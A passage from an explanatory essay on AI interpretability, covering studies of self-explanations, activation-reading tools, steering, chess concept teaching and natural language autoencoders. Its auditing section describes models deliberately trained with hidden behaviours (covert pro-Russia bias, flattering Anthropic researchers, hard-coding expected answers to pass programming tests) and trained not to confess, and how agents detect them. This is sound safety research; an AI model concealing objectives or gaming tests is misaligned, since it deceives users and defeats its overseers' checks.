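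Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions with and without its explanations. For example, a participant might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. In the first phase, participants saw only the earlier answer. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of it.

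The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions therefore seems too strong. On follow-up questions written by language models, people's accuracy fell by two points for one model, rose by one point for another and stayed the same for the third.

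The participants' comments help explain why the gain was small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant could infer from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant wrongly inferred what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

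*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when people use an AI's advice to do a difficult task. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding explanations raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not raise their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent. These participants were trying to get the right answer, which is a different skill from predicting the AI, but an explanation could likewise make our applicant more confident without improving their predictions.

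### AI models as stand-ins for people

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often use a second AI model as the predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one predictor with explanations and another without, and scores the explanations by how much more accurate the first predictor is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers helped an AI predictor.

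These results may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also tested AI judges, and explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for people. The AI judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from being more willing to answer when given explanations. On the questions that people also attempted, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time. An AI predictor can also bypass the explanation, a problem mentioned in the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It might answer the question itself and assume that the other model would agree.

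Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used AI predictors to test tools that read a model's internal activity. They began with surprising behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to describe a function that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds the result down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, down from 26 of 30.

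The researchers assembled 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour, roughly half of them true, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge each one. Opus always saw the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools. A sparse autoencoder listed Gemma's active features, a natural language autoencoder described Gemma's activity in English, and an activation oracle answered questions about that activity. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this did not change when the researchers replaced Opus with predictors from other companies or allowed more tool use.

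The tools usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected, but left out the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. So Opus, much like our applicant, had a list of contributors but no rule.

Karvonen and colleagues did not allow patching or other interventions, because these would have come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against tracing circuits and testing them by intervention, as in the work on Dallas and Texas. The researchers suggest that predicting natural behaviour may require studying a model's weights or circuits as well as its activity.

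### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much each auditing tool helped, and researchers can't reuse people who have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of human teams.

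Researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

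| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads or alters the model's internal activity. Tools that do so helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, the agent did three to four points worse on average with them than without.

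In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to government regulation, and the agent then found the model's bias against regulating AI in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with only one success using chat alone. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with a helper that writes passages for the model to continue, so finding this bias didn't require looking inside the model.

In another case, the model's flaw was that it cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming contests, which were a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. Success in these exercises therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool, and a more capable agent might have done better with the same features.

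Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the current conversation. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the prompt. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers left no such trace, because its cause was visible in the names of the inputs.

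An auditor who finds the flaw has learned that the model favours Russia, but may not know why it does so or what happens inside it when it does. A developer can learn from an audit not to release a model, even if the auditor's understanding falls short of the standard that Strevens or Grimm would set.

### Steering without an explanation

Someone who understands a mechanism can often control it, so successful control may look like evidence of understanding. Steering shows why it is weak evidence. Researchers record a model's activity for contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and take the difference, v. While the model processes a new input, they replace its activity h at some layer with

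h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. They don't need to know how the model computes h or what the later layers do with it.

Suppose the bank's engineer adds 15 to the program's running total and our applicant gets the loan. The extra points would have the same effect whether the program normally gives 15 points for a postcode, a house price or a star sign. The test shows that the total affects the decision, but not how the program arrives at the total.

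Steering can also change something other than the trait it is named for. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads. The steering may have made the models more willing to confess, whether or not they had a fault.

Attempts to control a model can also fail when researchers have found something real in it. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe accurately reads a concept from a model's activity, but pushing the activity in the same direction does not reliably change the behaviour. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a stronger test than either reading a concept or pushing the activity, because the explanation predicted the specific answer the model then gave.

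### Teaching chess grandmasters

Researchers who have learned something from a network should be able to teach it to others. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good subject for this test because it plays better than any person. In a 2025 PNAS study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that did not seem to appear in human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

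The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after the lesson. Joshi and colleagues call the evidence that such concepts can improve grandmasters' play remarkable.

This evidence is also limited. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Some of the improvement may have come from general practice with AlphaZero's style. Testing this would require other grandmasters to spend the same time on AlphaZero positions that did not share a concept. Grandmasters are also exceptionally good at learning from a few chess positions, so the same lesson might not help an ordinary player.

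The lesson used examples rather than definitions, so a player could improve without being able to state the concept, like the people who predicted what Baer and colleagues' imaginary AI would do but could not state its rule. The grandmasters also learned mainly about chess. They could find better moves without knowing how AlphaZero represents a position or chooses between moves. The study is an encouraging example of understanding the world through a model, as Sullivan describes, but it provides much less evidence about whether anyone understands the model.

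### What interpretability should aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for full explanations of large models. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search will probably fail because large models are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up; meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

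The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured everything the model did, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short summary must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Critics think interpretability research has a poor record. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same picture after researchers had replaced the network's parameters with random ones. A study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because a simple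 baseline had beaten them at detecting harmful requests.

The compression argument is convincing against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but less so against explanations of single behaviours. The trigonometric explanation of modular addition fits on a page, although the network has many thousands of parameters, because most of the details don't affect why the answer is right. Someone worried about rare disasters still can't assume that the omitted details are harmless.

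Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to change behaviour, for example by making models more honest. This could well make models safer, but as with steering, the developer may still not know why the method works or when it will stop working.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed what it called a pragmatic approach. Joshi and colleagues describe it as trying to improve results on measurable proxy tasks instead of treating explanation as the goal. A proxy task has a known answer and resembles a problem whose answer is unknown. For example, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and test whether a tool finds it, since a tool that misses a planted flaw will probably also miss one that arose by accident.

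The *AuditBench* results give good reason to measure tools this way. Without the comparison to a method that needs fewer resources, finding the bias against regulation with a sparse autoencoder would have looked like a major success for interpretability.

A proxy may not resemble the real problem closely enough, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge of their own test. Developers most want interpretability tools for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested. A tool that does well on planted flaws might fail on these questions without anyone noticing.

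Barez and colleagues contrast the pragmatic approach with ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding. ARC's work on tiny networks and the research on compact proofs partly share this aim. A complete explanation would cover even failures that nobody had thought to plant, which no collection of proxy tasks can guarantee. But ARC has not yet fully explained all of its tiny networks, so complete explanations of large models remain a hope. The pragmatic approach can already show which tools help with which tasks.

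### Explanations written by machines

People can't inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers increasingly ask AI models to do it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool that Karvonen and colleagues later tested. One copy of a language model turns internal activity into a few short English phrases. A second copy reads only the phrases and tries to reconstruct the activity. The method is indirect because, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

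If h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activity, researchers measure success by

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E takes the average over many examples. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this measures the wrong thing. Suppose a description says that some activity occurs with words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy might need only the first half to reconstruct the activity, so the second half, which describes the activity's causal role, could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both pick out Texas, but only the second helps explain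 how a model got from Dallas to Austin.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it most, but removing false claims on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated false ones. This suggests that a false claim can improve the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. The experiment covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was thinking. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that early training improved the descriptions on every test they tried, including whether the descriptions revealed that a hint had misled the model, but longer training could make them worse on some of these tests.

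Researchers can check some descriptions by intervening. When a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests are informative but worry about cases where no test is available. They mention experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs, and many people gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but nobody has a similar record of whether a model believed it was being tested.

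Researchers may learn nothing new even from correct descriptions. In one of the tool's best-known successes, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating English speakers as Russian, which led researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. One model had the right answer among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did in six. The tool could still have helped researchers choose which guess to investigate.

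Future interpreters may be much better than this. Suppose an interpreter could predict everything the bank's program would do, find its flaws and answer any what-if question, using an explanation far too long for a person to read. If understanding means knowing enough dependencies and being able to reason from them, there seems to be no reason a machine could not have it. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious insight would disagree, but they would need a test for understanding that does not rely on what the interpreter can do.

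Accurate predictions alone would not show that a model's behaviour is understood. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus. A different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a different test and reports that models do have such access. Whether or not they do, a trained predictor may be another opaque network, like Beisbart's weather forecaster.

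Even if the interpreter did understand the program, the bank's engineer might not. The engineer could ask about any applicant and get the right answer, like the clerk with the calculator. To learn more, the engineer would need the interpreter to find the parts of its explanation that a person can follow, and some of the explanation might be impossible for a person to follow.
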